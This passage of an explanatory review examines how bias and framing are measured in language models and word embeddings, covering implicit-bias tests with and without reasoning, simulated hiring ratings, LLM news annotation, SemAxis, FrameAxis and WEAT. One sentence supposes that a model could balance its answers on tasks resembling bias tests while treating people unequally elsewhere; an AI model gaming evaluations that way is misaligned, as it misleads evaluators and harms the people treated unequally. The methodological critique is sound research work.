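The study's preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), covers 21 stereotypes and eight models. Apsel and Jones report significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of the stereotypes, although the models showed little bias when asked about the groups directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast for seven models in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, but in most cases the models paired negative words with *transgender* and positive ones with *cisgender*.

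This test measures what a model writes, so it avoids the problem of crowded vectors. But like d, it can turn a weak association into a high score. A model will score 1 if it assigns Julia an only slightly higher probability than Ben for every family word, does the reverse for every career word, and always writes the more probable name. The prompt also provides no basis for choosing between the names except their associations. A person who had to write Julia or Ben after *wedding* might choose Julia without believing anything about women and marriage.

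The test would matter more if its scores predicted what models do in other tasks. Bai and colleagues also gave the models related decisions to make, and according to Jessica (2024) in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, the implicit biases predicted those decisions. This is closer to a test of behaviour than WEAT is, but it still compares one short prompt with another. A model used in hiring would have far more information about each candidate than a name.

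### Scores after step-by-step reasoning

Many newer models can write out reasoning steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this changes the score. They took the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and ran each test 50 times per model, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
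| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the scores of GPT and Claude by more than two thirds and left those of Gemini and Llama almost unchanged. The reduction is more convincing for Claude, because Apsel and Jones tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. For GPT they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

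Apsel and Jones then asked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. *Cause*, for example, often occurs near *damage* and *illness*, and *restore* near *peace* and *health*. Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like *cause* with unpleasant words and words like *restore* with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. This suggests that the GPT and Claude models recognise a social stereotype and avoid it, while the underlying associations remain. But the evidence is limited, because it comes from a single set of eight neutral words, compared with 15 tests of social bias.

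Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a lower score may not mean less bias. A model could learn to balance its answers on a task that looks like a bias test and still treat people unequally elsewhere. A score is of little use for comparing models unless the researcher also reports whether reasoning was on.

In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in the internal vectors of four small open models. They described a person by race, age, religion and nine other attributes, and measured how strongly the vector for *person* was associated with pleasant or unpleasant words, using the lists of Caliskan and colleagues. Then they told the model to check its understanding for stereotypes and measured again. The variance of this association across descriptions fell by 73 to 88 per cent, depending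 on the model.

They also report that reflection amplified the bias for some groups, but this may come partly from the formula. Like d, their score for a single category divides the difference between two groups by the overall standard deviation. If the variance falls by 73 per cent, the standard deviation falls by about 48 per cent, so a difference that shrank by 40 per cent would produce a score about 15 per cent higher than before. The undivided difference would show whether any group fared worse after reflection.

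### Job postings

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, ran WEAT alongside a simulated hiring task. They wrote 40 job postings with the help of a language model. Twenty used words such as *competitive* and *decisive*, which earlier research had linked to male-dominated jobs, and twenty used words such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. They then prompted six small open-weight chat models to act as a recruitment agent and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender and no other background.

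| Candidate | Competitive wording | Cooperative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference was statistically significant for women but not for men. For WEAT, the researchers used the postings as target words and the 2017 male and female terms as attribute words. The competitive postings were closer to the male terms in both embedding models, with d between 1.01 and 1.45.

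The WEAT result and the ratings agree in direction, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi caution that they come from different models. The WEAT vectors come from Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, and none of the six chat models used them. The researchers therefore call the WEAT result indirect evidence that corroborates the ratings without explaining them. Even "corroborates" may be too strong, because they had checked the postings against lists of stereotypically masculine and feminine words, so a high d mostly confirms that the two sets of postings differ as intended.

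Their other results also show that the two measures are only loosely related. Job titles alone had a d of 1.42 in one embedding model and 1.45 in the other, compared with 1.01 and 1.45 for the full descriptions. But the wording had no significant effect on the chat models' recommendations when they were given only the titles, whereas it lowered their ratings for women by 0.69 points when they were given only the descriptions. When the same models played a female job seeker, they expressed about equal interest in both kinds of posting. The postings were identical in the two roles, so their WEAT scores could not have predicted the difference.

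Postings that demanded "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities lowered every group's ratings compared with postings that stressed equal opportunity. Black candidates' ratings fell the most, by 2.20 points, compared with 1.00 for White candidates. Yet White candidates had the lowest average rating with both kinds of posting, 7.16 with the inclusive wording and 6.16 with the other. The researchers did not run WEAT for race, but someone who knew only that European-American names were closer to pleasant words in the 2017 tests would probably have predicted the opposite.

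## How does computational framing analysis use word embeddings?

A job posting that stresses competition and one that stresses teamwork differ in framing as well as in their associations with gender. Researchers have traditionally studied framing by reading the texts. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) had two people develop a codebook of seven frames from US articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic, then use it to label 100 articles. After two rounds, the two readers agreed on 95 per cent of the labels. But labelling all 3,314 articles the researchers had collected would have taken much longer, and other collections are far larger.

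Several kinds of program can take over some of this work.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Articles that people have labelled with frames | A frame label for each new article |
| Topic model | Unlabelled articles | Lists of keywords, and how much of each topic an article contains |
| Analysis of grammar | Sentences, and the people or events of interest | Pairs of words such as *gunman* and *alleged* |
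| Analysis of events | Articles | Linked events, such as paying a fine and then becoming a resident |
| Large language model | An article and written instructions | Labels, ratings and explanations |
| FrameAxis | Ready-made word vectors, pairs of opposites and a text | The text's lean along each pair, and how heavily it uses the pair |

### Labels, topics and events

Many classifiers learn from the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of news articles that people have labelled with 15 broad frames, such as "economic" and "crime and punishment". Das, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives*, trained a version of RoBERTa on 1,772 of its immigration articles. On new articles its F1 score was 0.66. (F1 combines the share of a frame's predicted labels that are correct with the share of its articles that the program finds, and 1 is perfect.)

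Even a perfectly accurate classifier would give some opposite framings the same label. Das and colleagues point out that an article saying immigrants fill labour shortages and one saying they drive down wages both get the label "economic".

Topic models don't need labelled articles. In *OpenFraming*, Smith, Tofu and colleagues (2020) built a free website that runs them for researchers who don't write code. The model finds sets of words that often appear in the same articles, and a person then names each set. In coverage of Covid-19, *pandemic*, *job*, *economy* and *unemployment* might be named "economic consequences", which is a recognised frame. *Season*, *player*, *sport* and *game* might be named "the impact on the sports industry", but Smith and colleagues consider it debatable whether that is a frame. They recommend using topics to get ideas for frames, then labelling about 100 articles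 per frame and training a classifier on them.

Neither method captures much about who did what to whom. Ali and Hassan (2023), in *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)*, used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find the words that describe a particular person or event. From a sentence about an 18-year-old gunman who shot 19 children, the parser extracts *gunman* together with *18-year-old*, whereas a list of the sentence's words would not show who was 18. They applied the method to 100 reports of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and found that right-leaning outlets more often called the shooter *alleged* or *suspected*.

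Ali and Hassan had more difficulty turning such pairs into frames. They grouped the describing words automatically by their BERT vectors, but found the groups incoherent and sorted the words by hand instead. Some of their conclusions are also questionable. For example, they write that right-leaning outlets made the shooter seem younger because only those outlets used *teenage* and *young*, but left-leaning outlets wrote *18-year-old* 26 times and right-leaning outlets only 10.

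*Exploration of Framing Biases in Polarized Online Content Consumption* (Reiter-Haas, 2023) shows what grammar adds by converting health articles into graphs that record who performs each action and on whom. In mainstream media, the subject of *prevent* was typically vaccination and the object was the virus, while in conspiracy media the government prevented individuals from doing things. A method that only counts words would miss this contrast because the verb is the same.

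Das and colleagues define an event as a verb and its object. Their program predicts whether one event in an article precedes or causes another, and a language model writes out each linked pair as a sentence. The program then groups similar sentences into narratives, such as the arrest of people who smuggle immigrants. To check the groups, annotators read three sentences at a time and tried to pick the one that came from a different group. They were right 67.5 per cent of the time for immigration but only 37.5 per cent for gun control, barely better than guessing. Adding the narratives to the immigration classifier raised its F1 from 0.66 to 0.67, which is less than the variation between training runs, though the narratives may help a reader understand the reasons for a label.

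### Language models as annotators

A large language model can follow instructions much like those in a human coder's codebook. In *The Media Bias Detector* (2026), Haider, Tohidi and colleagues describe a system that visits news homepages five times a day and passes the leading articles to GPT-4o, which assigns each one a topic, a political lean from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican) and a tone from −5 to +5. The model also classifies sentences as fact, opinion or quotation and lists who is quoted. The researchers have released data for more than 140,000 articles that ten publishers ran in 2024.

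The researchers compared GPT-4o with three doctoral students in communication on 50 articles. GPT-4o's ratings of lean correlated with the students' at 0.80 on average, and the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.76. For tone, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.77. The researchers had chosen articles from across the full range of both scales, which makes high correlations more likely. The correlations between GPT-4o and the students, and among the students, would probably be lower on an ordinary day's news, which has fewer extreme articles.

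Haider and colleagues decline to give any article or publisher a "bias score", because that would require an unbiased article to compare it with. Two readers can agree that an article favours the Republicans and still disagree about whether a fair article would have done the same. It seems right to follow their example, and the same reasoning applies to scores from embeddings.

The results for mpox were less favourable. Kunjar and colleagues found that generative models consistently did worse than human coders, and sometimes worse than smaller models trained on labelled articles. Judging whether an article sides with a party may be easier than recognising one of seven frames that researchers devised for a single epidemic. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the mpox study from 2025, so current models may do better at both tasks.

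Several of these systems already use embeddings in a supporting role. Haider and colleagues, for example, use the cosine between article vectors to find reports of the same event, which works because such reports share content. Vector similarity is less suited to identifying framing. In *Evaluating the Ability of Computationally Extracted Narrative Maps to Encode Media Framing*, Concha Macías and Keith Norambuena (2024) tested a method that links news stories largely by the similarity of their vectors. It linked a story about the Parkland school shooter's swastika-etched ammunition magazines to one about a Parkland teacher who left a loaded gun in a bathroom. The two stories have similar content, but human coders had given them different frames.

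Closeness between two texts in the embedding space mostly indicates a shared subject. To study emphasis, a researcher can instead choose a direction in the space, such as the one from *illegal* to *legal*, and measure how far words lie along it.

### SemAxis: one vector per community

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, developed this idea to compare how different communities use the same word. They took 732 pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, after crowd workers had confirmed that the words really were opposites. To build an axis, they average the vectors at each pole and subtract one average from the other. A word's score is its cosine with the result:

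score(w) = cos(w, V₊ − V₋)

On an axis from *bad* to *good*, a positive score means that the word leans towards *good*.

An and colleagues first trained word2vec on 20 million Reddit comments, then continued the training separately on each forum's comments. As a result, *gun* has one vector for a forum of Donald Trump's supporters and another for a forum of Bernie Sanders's supporters.

The first stage is necessary because a single forum contains too little text. Vectors trained on the Sanders forum alone solved 42.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 67.9 per cent for the large Reddit sample. The second stage must be short, because too much training on a small forum erases the general relations between words that make an axis meaningful. The researchers stopped after ten passes through the comments for the Sanders forum.

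They tested the method on sentiment, the one axis for which good reference data exist. Using a Google News embedding, they tried 100 pairs of a positive and a negative word as poles and checked how well each pair separated words that people had rated positive from words they had rated negative. They measured the probability that a random positive word scores above a random negative one, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. The average was 78.2 per cent. *Good* and *bad* scored 92.4 per cent, but *happy* and *evil* scored only 67.2 per cent. Adding the ten nearest words to each pole raised the average to 80.6 per cent and the worst result to over 71 per cent.

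An axis built from a single pair of words is therefore fragile, although *happy* and *evil* are not really opposites and a pair of dictionary antonyms would probably do better. The test also covers only one of the method's many possible axes, and nobody has comparable ratings of how *casual* or *hardcore* a word is.

In the comparison of political forums, *immigration* was unexpectedly more positive on the sentiment axis among Trump's supporters than among Sanders's. When An and colleagues read the comments, they found that Trump's supporters often wrote that they "agree" with or "support" banning immigration. The vector for *immigration* had moved towards *support*, but it did not encode that the commenters supported a ban.

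On an axis from disrespect to respect, most words for minority groups were closer to disrespect in the Trump forum, as the researchers had expected. They present this as an advantage of having many axes, although reading the comments, rather than adding an axis, explained the earlier odd result. A researcher who tries another axis whenever the first gives an odd result will end up confirming what they already believed.

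### FrameAxis: bias and intensity

FrameAxis, by the same three researchers and Elise Jing, applies such axes to whole texts. Kwak and colleagues collected 1,828 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary database, and dropped 207 that were missing from the GloVe embedding of web pages that Caliskan and colleagues used in 2017. Each of the remaining 1,621 pairs defines a microframe. FrameAxis uses a single word for each pole and omits the nearby words that made SemAxis more stable.

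The contribution of a word w to a microframe is its cosine with the axis:

c(w) = cos(w, v₊ − v₋)

Microframe bias is the average contribution of all the words in the text. If n(w) is the number of times that w occurs,

B = Σ n(w) × c(w) / Σ n(w)

Opposite words can cancel out in this average. A text that keeps returning to the contrast between legal and illegal immigration could have a bias of zero, just like a recipe. The second measure, microframe intensity, tells these apart. It averages the squared distance of each contribution from B₀, the microframe bias of the whole collection of texts:

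I = Σ n(w) × (c(w) − B₀)² / Σ n(w)

This example uses the invented headline "Court frees illegal border crossers" and an axis that runs from *illegal* to *legal*, so negative numbers mean *illegal*. It assumes that B₀ is −0.02 and that the contributions are as follows.

| Word | c(w) | (c(w) − B₀)² |
|---|---|---|
| court | 0.15 | 0.0289 |
| frees | 0.05 | 0.0049 |
| illegal | −0.40 | 0.1444 |
| border | −0.10 | 0.0064 |
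| crossers | −0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Average | −0.07 | 0.0371 |

The headline has a microframe bias of −0.07 and an intensity of 0.037. Most of both comes from the word *illegal*, which supplies 78 per cent of the intensity. The other four words alone would have a bias of about +0.01, slightly towards *legal*.

A second headline might contain both *legal* and *illegal*, with contributions of 0.40, −0.40, 0.05, −0.05 and 0. Its bias would be 0, but its intensity would be 0.065, well above that of the first headline. Words whose vectors pointed in random directions would have an intensity of about 1/300, or 0.003, around a baseline of zero, because the vectors have 300 dimensions.

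Intensity depends partly on bias. It equals the variance of the contributions within the text plus (B − B₀)², so a strong lean automatically raises it. In the first headline, the variance is 0.0346 and the squared term is 0.0025. This may explain a little of the correlation that Kwak and colleagues found in restaurant reviews, where microframes that differed more in bias between positive and negative reviews also tended to differ more in intensity.

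The scores are easier to check with a third quantity, each word's share of the bias, which is n(w) × c(w) / Σ n(w). Comparing these shares between two sets of texts shows which words are responsible for a difference. In positive reviews of food, for instance, *delicious* made up 1.2 per cent of the words, against 0.1 per cent in the other reviews, and it contributed strongly to the positive reviews' bias towards *savory*. The word *savory* itself was not among the top contributors. WEAT has no equivalent quantity, and Brunet and colleagues had to use influence functions to trace a WEAT score back to the articles behind it.

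### What the null model compares

To judge whether a bias of −0.07 is unusual, Kwak and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from the whole collection, each as large as the text in question, and calculate the bias and intensity of every sample. If the text's value falls among the most extreme 5 per cent of samples, they call the microframe significant. They then rank the significant microframes by effect size, which here means the text's value minus the average of the samples:

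η = B − average B of the samples

Unlike WEAT's d, this effect size has no standard deviation in it, so it keeps the absolute size of the difference.

η compares a newspaper with the rest of the collection, not with a neutral text. If every newspaper leaned heavily towards *illegal*, one that leaned as heavily as the rest would have an η near zero. Haider and colleagues' point about the lack of an unbiased article applies here too.

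The 5 per cent threshold is also lenient for a method that tests 1,621 microframes at once. Even if a text were a random sample of the collection, about 81 microframes would appear significant. Correcting for so many tests would require p-values of around 0.00003, but 1,000 samples can't produce values below about 0.001. Ranking by effect size helps, since the largest differences are the least likely to be due to chance, but a microframe far down the list deserves little trust.

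### Ten opposites against ten random ones

Kwak and colleagues first tested FrameAxis on restaurant reviews sorted by aspect (food, service, price and ambience) and sentiment (positive or negative). For each of the eight combinations, such as positive reviews of service, 15 crowd workers saw two sets of ten microframes and chose the set that better described the reviews. One set held the significant microframes with the largest effect sizes, and the other was random. In the test of bias, the workers also saw which pole each microframe leaned towards, which the researchers assigned arbitrarily for the random set.

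| | Correct choices | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microframe bias | 87.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Microframe intensity | 75.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of answers right. With 120 answers in each test, both averages are clearly better than that, but the results for the weakest combinations are not. For bias in negative reviews of price, 10 of 15 answers were correct, and guessing would do at least that well about 15 per cent of the time.

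Randomly chosen pairs of opposites are a weak baseline. Most of the 1,621 pairs have nothing to do with restaurants, so workers could easily reject a set that includes *irreligious* and *religious*. In the bias test, workers could also succeed by choosing whichever set had pleasant words highlighted for a positive review, so a plain sentiment tool might have done as well. The workers' mistakes are consistent with this, since they tended to choose the random set when it happened to contain a general pair such as *positive* and *negative*.

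A harder test would compare the top ten microframes for positive reviews of service with the top ten for positive reviews of food, so that both sets were pleasant and concerned restaurants. Another would compare the top ten with ten pairs picked by a person who had read the reviews. Some of the top microframes might do poorly on these tests, such as those on which negative reviews of price leaned towards *judgmental* and *unoriginal*.

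In a further check, the pair *bad* and *good* had an average rank of 1.5 among 1,621 microframes for how well it separated positive from negative reviews, while *irreligious* and *religious* had an average rank of 1,299. This confirms that the method can detect sentiment, as An and colleagues had already shown for SemAxis. But neither test covers texts that have the same sentiment but different framing.

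### Fifty thousand headlines

The application to news is closer to what framing researchers want. Kwak and colleagues used AllSides, a company that classifies news sources by political leaning, to collect 50,073 headlines on many issues from 572 liberal and conservative outlets. For headlines about immigration, they used the word pair *illegal* and *legal*. Their chart omits outlets with fewer than 20 immigration headlines.

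Conservative outlets on average leaned further towards *illegal* than liberal ones and had higher intensity, because of differences in word shares. Conservative headlines used *illegal* much more often than the rest and also favoured *amnesty* and *patrol*. Liberal headlines used *illegal* much less and favoured *reform* and *legal*.

This makes the result credible, but it also makes the embedding look less necessary. Counting the word *illegal* in each outlet's headlines would have shown much the same contrast without relying on vectors that may be unreliable. The counts and the axis would give different results mainly for words such as *amnesty*, where the embedding also captures the word's tendency to appear with *illegal*.

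The embedding is more useful in the analysis of gun policy, where Kwak and colleagues searched for microframes on which conservative and liberal headlines differed. They examined the microframe that runs from *relaxed* to *tense*, and found that liberal outlets leaned further towards *tense*. The two headlines they show as nearest to *tense* don't contain the word. Their scores came from other words, such as *violence* and *gunfight*. A researcher would probably not have thought of counting *tense*. However, Kwak and colleagues chose this microframe because it separated the two sides' headlines strongly in intensity, so confirming the difference would require a new set of headlines.

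FrameAxis can also pick microframes without using the news texts, by measuring how close the pole words are to a topic word. For *waiter*, this gives pairs such as *impolite* and *polite*. For *abortion*, Kwak and colleagues judged that the four closest pairs captured key dimensions of the debate, but conservative and liberal outlets did not differ significantly on any of them. The two sides may frame abortion alike in their headlines, but it seems more likely that they differ in ways these four pairs don't measure.

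Even a clear lean can be hard to interpret. Reiter-Haas reports using FrameAxis with moral opposites, such as care and harm, on political tweets. The US results matched earlier findings about each party's moral emphasis. In Austrian tweets about Covid-19, the left-leaning Social Democrats stressed authority and the ruling conservatives stressed care, the reverse of what the researchers expected. The Social Democrats' leader was an epidemiologist who kept urging people to listen to doctors and scientists, while the government's slogans were about looking after one another. The scores reflected the campaign messages of that moment rather than the parties' moral outlooks.

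Kwak and colleagues write that their method cannot replace close reading and that they do not expect microframes to match the frames experts identify. In Entman's terms, a frame may define a problem, blame someone for it and recommend a remedy, whereas a lean towards *illegal* covers at most part of the problem definition.

### WEAT on the same axis

WEAT and FrameAxis look different on the page, but they share most of their algebra. WEAT's hidden axis runs from b̂ to â, the averages of its attribute vectors after scaling to length 1. A word's association is the dot product of its own unit vector, ŵ, with that axis:

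s(w, A, B) = ŵ · (â − b̂)

A word's contribution in FrameAxis is

c(w) = ŵ · (v₊ − v₋) / |v₊ − v₋|

With one word at each pole and pole vectors of equal length, the two differ only by a constant. If the cosine between the poles is k, then

c(w) = s(w) / √(2 − 2k)

Kwak and colleagues report that *immigrant* has a cosine of 0.362 with *legal* and 0.463 with *illegal*, so the difference, s, is −0.101. Opposites tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. If the cosine between *legal* and *illegal*, k, were 0.68 and both vectors had length 1, the vector from *illegal* to *legal* would have length 0.8. The cosine of *immigrant* with that vector, c, would then be −0.101 / 0.8, or about −0.13.

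The formula for FrameAxis subtracts one pole vector from the other without first scaling them, and their lengths may differ. Suppose the poles are at right angles, with lengths of 3 and 1, and a word has a cosine of 0.5 with each. WEAT gives the word an association of zero, but FrameAxis gives it (1.5 − 0.5) / √10, or about 0.32 towards the longer pole. Since vector length depends on word frequency, scores on a microframe whose poles differ greatly in frequency could be skewed in this way. Scaling both poles to length 1 before subtracting would prevent this.

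The link extends to whole texts. If the target sets are the words of a conservative and a liberal outlet, the numerator of WEAT's d is, up to a constant, the difference in microframe bias between the two outlets. FrameAxis differs from WEAT mainly in that it counts a word every time it occurs, so common words dominate the score. WEAT counts each listed word once, which is how rare words like *hers* and *astronomy* came to dominate a score.

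### When bias in the vectors is an error

The two methods use this shared axis to answer different questions. In the first, the researcher trains vectors on the texts under study and measures where certain words lie on the axis. WEAT on the *New York Times* archive, SemAxis and the studies of regional tweets all work this way. In the second, which FrameAxis uses, the researcher takes pre-trained vectors, keeps them fixed and averages the positions on the axis of the words in a text.

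| | Vectors trained on the texts | Vectors fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do these words lie in this community's vectors? | Which way do the words in this text lean? |
| Text needed | A large corpus, or further training from a general embedding | As little as one headline |
| If *immigrant* lies near *illegal* | A finding about the texts | A measurement error |
| Local meanings of a word | Can show up in its vector | Lost |

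The third row matters most for interpretation. If vectors trained on a newspaper's archive place *immigrant* near *illegal*, that is a finding about the newspaper's language, subject to all the doubts about frequency and word choice. In FrameAxis, the vectors are trained on billions of words of web pages that the newspaper did not write. Under the assumptions above, one use of *immigrant* in a five-word headline shifts the headline's bias by about −0.025, even if the headline is favorable, such as "Town welcomes its newest immigrant".

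The closeness of *food* to *savory* is a harmless example of the same problem. It raises the flavour score of every review that mentions food, even negative reviews.

Part of this error disappears when a researcher compares two outlets. The difference between their biases is

B₁ − B₂ = Σ [p₁(w) − p₂(w)] × c(w)

where p₁(w) and p₂(w) are the shares of each outlet's words that are w. If both outlets use *immigrant* equally often, its contribution cancels, however wrong it is. If it makes up 6 per cent of the words in one outlet and 2 per cent in the other, a contribution of −0.13 moves the difference by about 0.005. The outlet that writes more about immigrants as people, and less about walls or budgets, then looks more concerned with illegality.

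To limit such errors, Kwak and colleagues removed topic words that they expected to be neutral, such as *immigration* in the headlines. They also suggest a routine for finding others: calculate the scores, inspect the words that contribute most, delete any that reflect a stereotype, and repeat until none remain. It is hard to know which words those are. The embedding may associate *amnesty* with *illegal* only because of how web pages use the word. But an editor may have chosen it over *reform* for that association, and deleting it would then remove the framing. The researcher has to decide, as with Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of neutral words.

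Running the same headlines through several embeddings would be a useful check. If conservative outlets lean further towards *illegal* whether the vectors come from web pages, news or books, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one embedding. But this check wouldn't detect an association that all three sources share, so it can't replace inspecting the words.

Training on the texts being studied avoids associations from other texts only if there is enough text. An and colleagues had to start from 20 million general Reddit comments, so each forum's vectors kept some of Reddit's general associations. But their method could detect that *soft* has different meanings when applied to sport and to toys, whereas FrameAxis with fixed vectors gives *soft* the same contribution in every context.

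Neither design accounts for how the words in a sentence fit together. Retrained vectors made *immigration* look popular with people who wanted to ban it, and fixed vectors placed the complaint "There was no ambience" nearer to *beautiful* than to *ugly*. Kwak and colleagues tried a model that produces one vector for a whole sentence, and it correctly placed the complaint nearer to "ambience is ugly" (similarity 0.62) than to "ambience is beautiful" (0.32). This is only a demonstration on one sentence. A sentence vector also does not divide neatly into contributions from single words, so a researcher who relied on it would lose the breakdown that showed how much of the immigration result came from the word *illegal*.

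## What can an association score show about a text's perspective?

A text's perspective is the standpoint it takes towards what it describes, including whose view it reports and whether it endorses that view. Much of this depends on how the words fit together, which word-based scores don't reflect. For example, FrameAxis gives "Police shot the man" and "The man shot police" the same score on every microframe because they contain the same four words, even though they describe opposite events. Word-based scores might still carry some information about perspective when researchers calculate them from thousands of articles, and several studies of news outlets have looked for it.

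### What disappears with word order

FrameAxis treats a text as a bag of words, an unordered list of words and their counts. Training vectors on the text doesn't capture word order either, because word2vec doesn't use it.

Agency is the most obvious thing an association score misses. A headline writer can play down the police's role in a shooting by writing "The man was shot" instead of "Police shot the man". On an axis from *violent* to *peaceful*, *police* might contribute −0.10, *shot* −0.30, *man* −0.02 and the other words nothing. Averaged over four words, "Police shot the man" then has a microframe bias of −0.105 and "The man was shot" one of −0.08. The second headline looks slightly more peaceful because *police* has gone. If *police* had leaned towards *peaceful* instead, with a contribution of 0.10, the same edit would have made the headline look more violent. Neither change measures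 who is responsible for the shooting.

The score also fails to capture negation, as in the restaurant review that complained of no ambience. People who campaign for migrants use the slogan "No human being is illegal". If *illegal* contributes −0.40, as in the earlier worked example, and the other words contribute nothing, the slogan's bias is −0.08, slightly further towards *illegal* than the −0.07 of the invented headline "Court frees illegal border crossers".

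Quotation causes a similar problem. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, distinguish using words to express a view from mentioning them to report or criticise someone else's. For example, a text that calls a vaccine dangerous and a text that objects to that claim can both contain the words *vaccine* and *dangerous*. They found that even the language models of the time confused use with mention, and so flagged replies to hate speech and misinformation as if the replies were themselves hateful or misleading. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. An average of word scores has no equivalent remedy, because it contains no information about who was speaking.

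A writer's tone can also contradict the words. Among the restaurant reviews about price that Kwak and colleagues scored, "Somewhat pricey but what the heck" was among those that leaned furthest towards *judgmental* and *unnecessary*, though the reviewer seems to be shrugging off the price. Irony is harder still to score, since it can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing a word. A columnist who sarcastically calls a bungled deportation raid "a triumph for law and order" will get the same score as a supporter who means it.

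This makes it hard to tell hostility from reports of hostility. A newspaper that exposes abuse against a minority has to describe it, which puts the group's name near insults. WEAT has the same weakness. In the *New York Times* experiment by Brunet and colleagues, an article about discrimination against female astronomers made the archive look less biased.

Comparing two outlets removes these errors only if the outlets negate and quote a word such as *illegal* equally often. Partisan outlets probably quote their opponents mainly to criticise them, in which case the errors don't cancel.

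### The headline nearest to *legal*

The immigration headlines in the FrameAxis study show how far one text can depart from the average. Liberal outlets leaned further towards *legal* on average, but the headline nearest to *legal* was "Why Trump's Immigration Order is Legal and Constitutional", from the conservative magazine *National Review*. The headline nearest to *illegal*, "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants", reported a more lenient policy and came from the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal*.

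Both headlines contain one of the two pole words, and in a text this short a single word can decide the score. A reader who used the axis to guess *National Review*'s side would probably guess wrong. The score isn't exactly mistaken, because the headline does stress legality, but it is the legality of the president's order, not of the immigrants. A microframe can show which aspect of an issue a text emphasises, but not what the writer applies it to, let alone which side the writer takes.

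Averages over many headlines are better evidence of perspective. Kwak and colleagues also scored headlines about the two main US parties on the axes from *bad* to *good* and from *irrational* to *rational*. Liberal outlets leaned towards *good* and *rational* in headlines about the Democrats, and conservative outlets did the same in headlines about the Republicans. This is reasonable evidence about the two collections of headlines. Each comparison covers a single party, so the difference can't arise just from one side writing more about Democrats. It could still arise from the choice of stories, since an outlet that reports a party's scandals will use more negative words than one that reports its election victories, even if both report neutrally.

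### Half a million articles and four kinds of embedding

In a larger test, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) trained separate embeddings on articles from liberal and conservative outlets and compared their WEAT scores. For their paper, *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, they collected 520,798 articles that 47 American outlets published between 2010 and 2021. They used AllSides' ratings to class 19 outlets as liberal, 10 as neutral and 18 as conservative, then measured gender, ethnic and religious bias in each group's articles.

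The researchers suspected that word2vec would perform poorly on rare words and small corpora, so they compared it with three alternatives. One trains a network to produce vectors from which a second network can't predict whether a word is rare or common. Another continues BERT's training on the articles, then uses it to produce a vector for a single word without a surrounding sentence. The last runs BERT on every sentence that contains the word and averages the resulting vectors.

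To check quality, they correlated the cosines between word pairs with people's similarity ratings. The table gives the range of these correlations over two sets of word pairs and all three groups of outlets, then the WEAT effect sizes for liberal and conservative articles.

| Embedding | Correlation with people's ratings | Gender (liberal / conservative) | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
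| word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.15 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.30 / −0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 1.17 / 1.18 |
| BERT, word alone | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.44 |
| BERT, averaged over sentences | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

The word2vec correlations are close to zero, so those vectors contain almost no usable information about meaning, and their WEAT scores deserve no weight. A corpus that was too small, which Spliethöver and colleagues suggest may be the cause, is unlikely to be the main reason. Their study had 285,398 liberal articles. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) trained word2vec on only 101,000 articles from HuffPost and 81,000 from Breitbart, and got correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 on the same two sets of word pairs. A problem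 in preparing the text, training the vectors or looking them up seems more likely, so the near-zero figures shouldn't count as evidence against word2vec in general.

Even without word2vec, the choice of algorithm affected the scores more than the articles' political leaning did. For the same conservative articles, the religion score was 0.44 with one version of BERT and 1.18 with the frequency-agnostic vectors. In the averaged BERT vectors, which matched people's ratings best, the gap between liberal and conservative articles was 0.04 for gender, 0.01 for ethnicity and 0.04 for religion, on a scale from −2 to 2. Differences this small could easily be due to which articles the researchers happened to collect, and resampling the articles would show whether they are.

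The paper is unclear about what counts as a good result. The text says that liberal articles should have positive scores and conservative ones negative scores, but the accuracy measure subtracts the liberal score from the conservative one and treats the largest positive difference as best. A perfect method would therefore score −4 on this measure if the text is right and +4 if the measure is right. The word2vec result for religion (0.30 for liberal articles and −0.30 for conservative ones) is either the best in the table or the worst. The measure is probably what the researchers intended, because when they discuss changes over time, they expect lower scores for liberal outlets.

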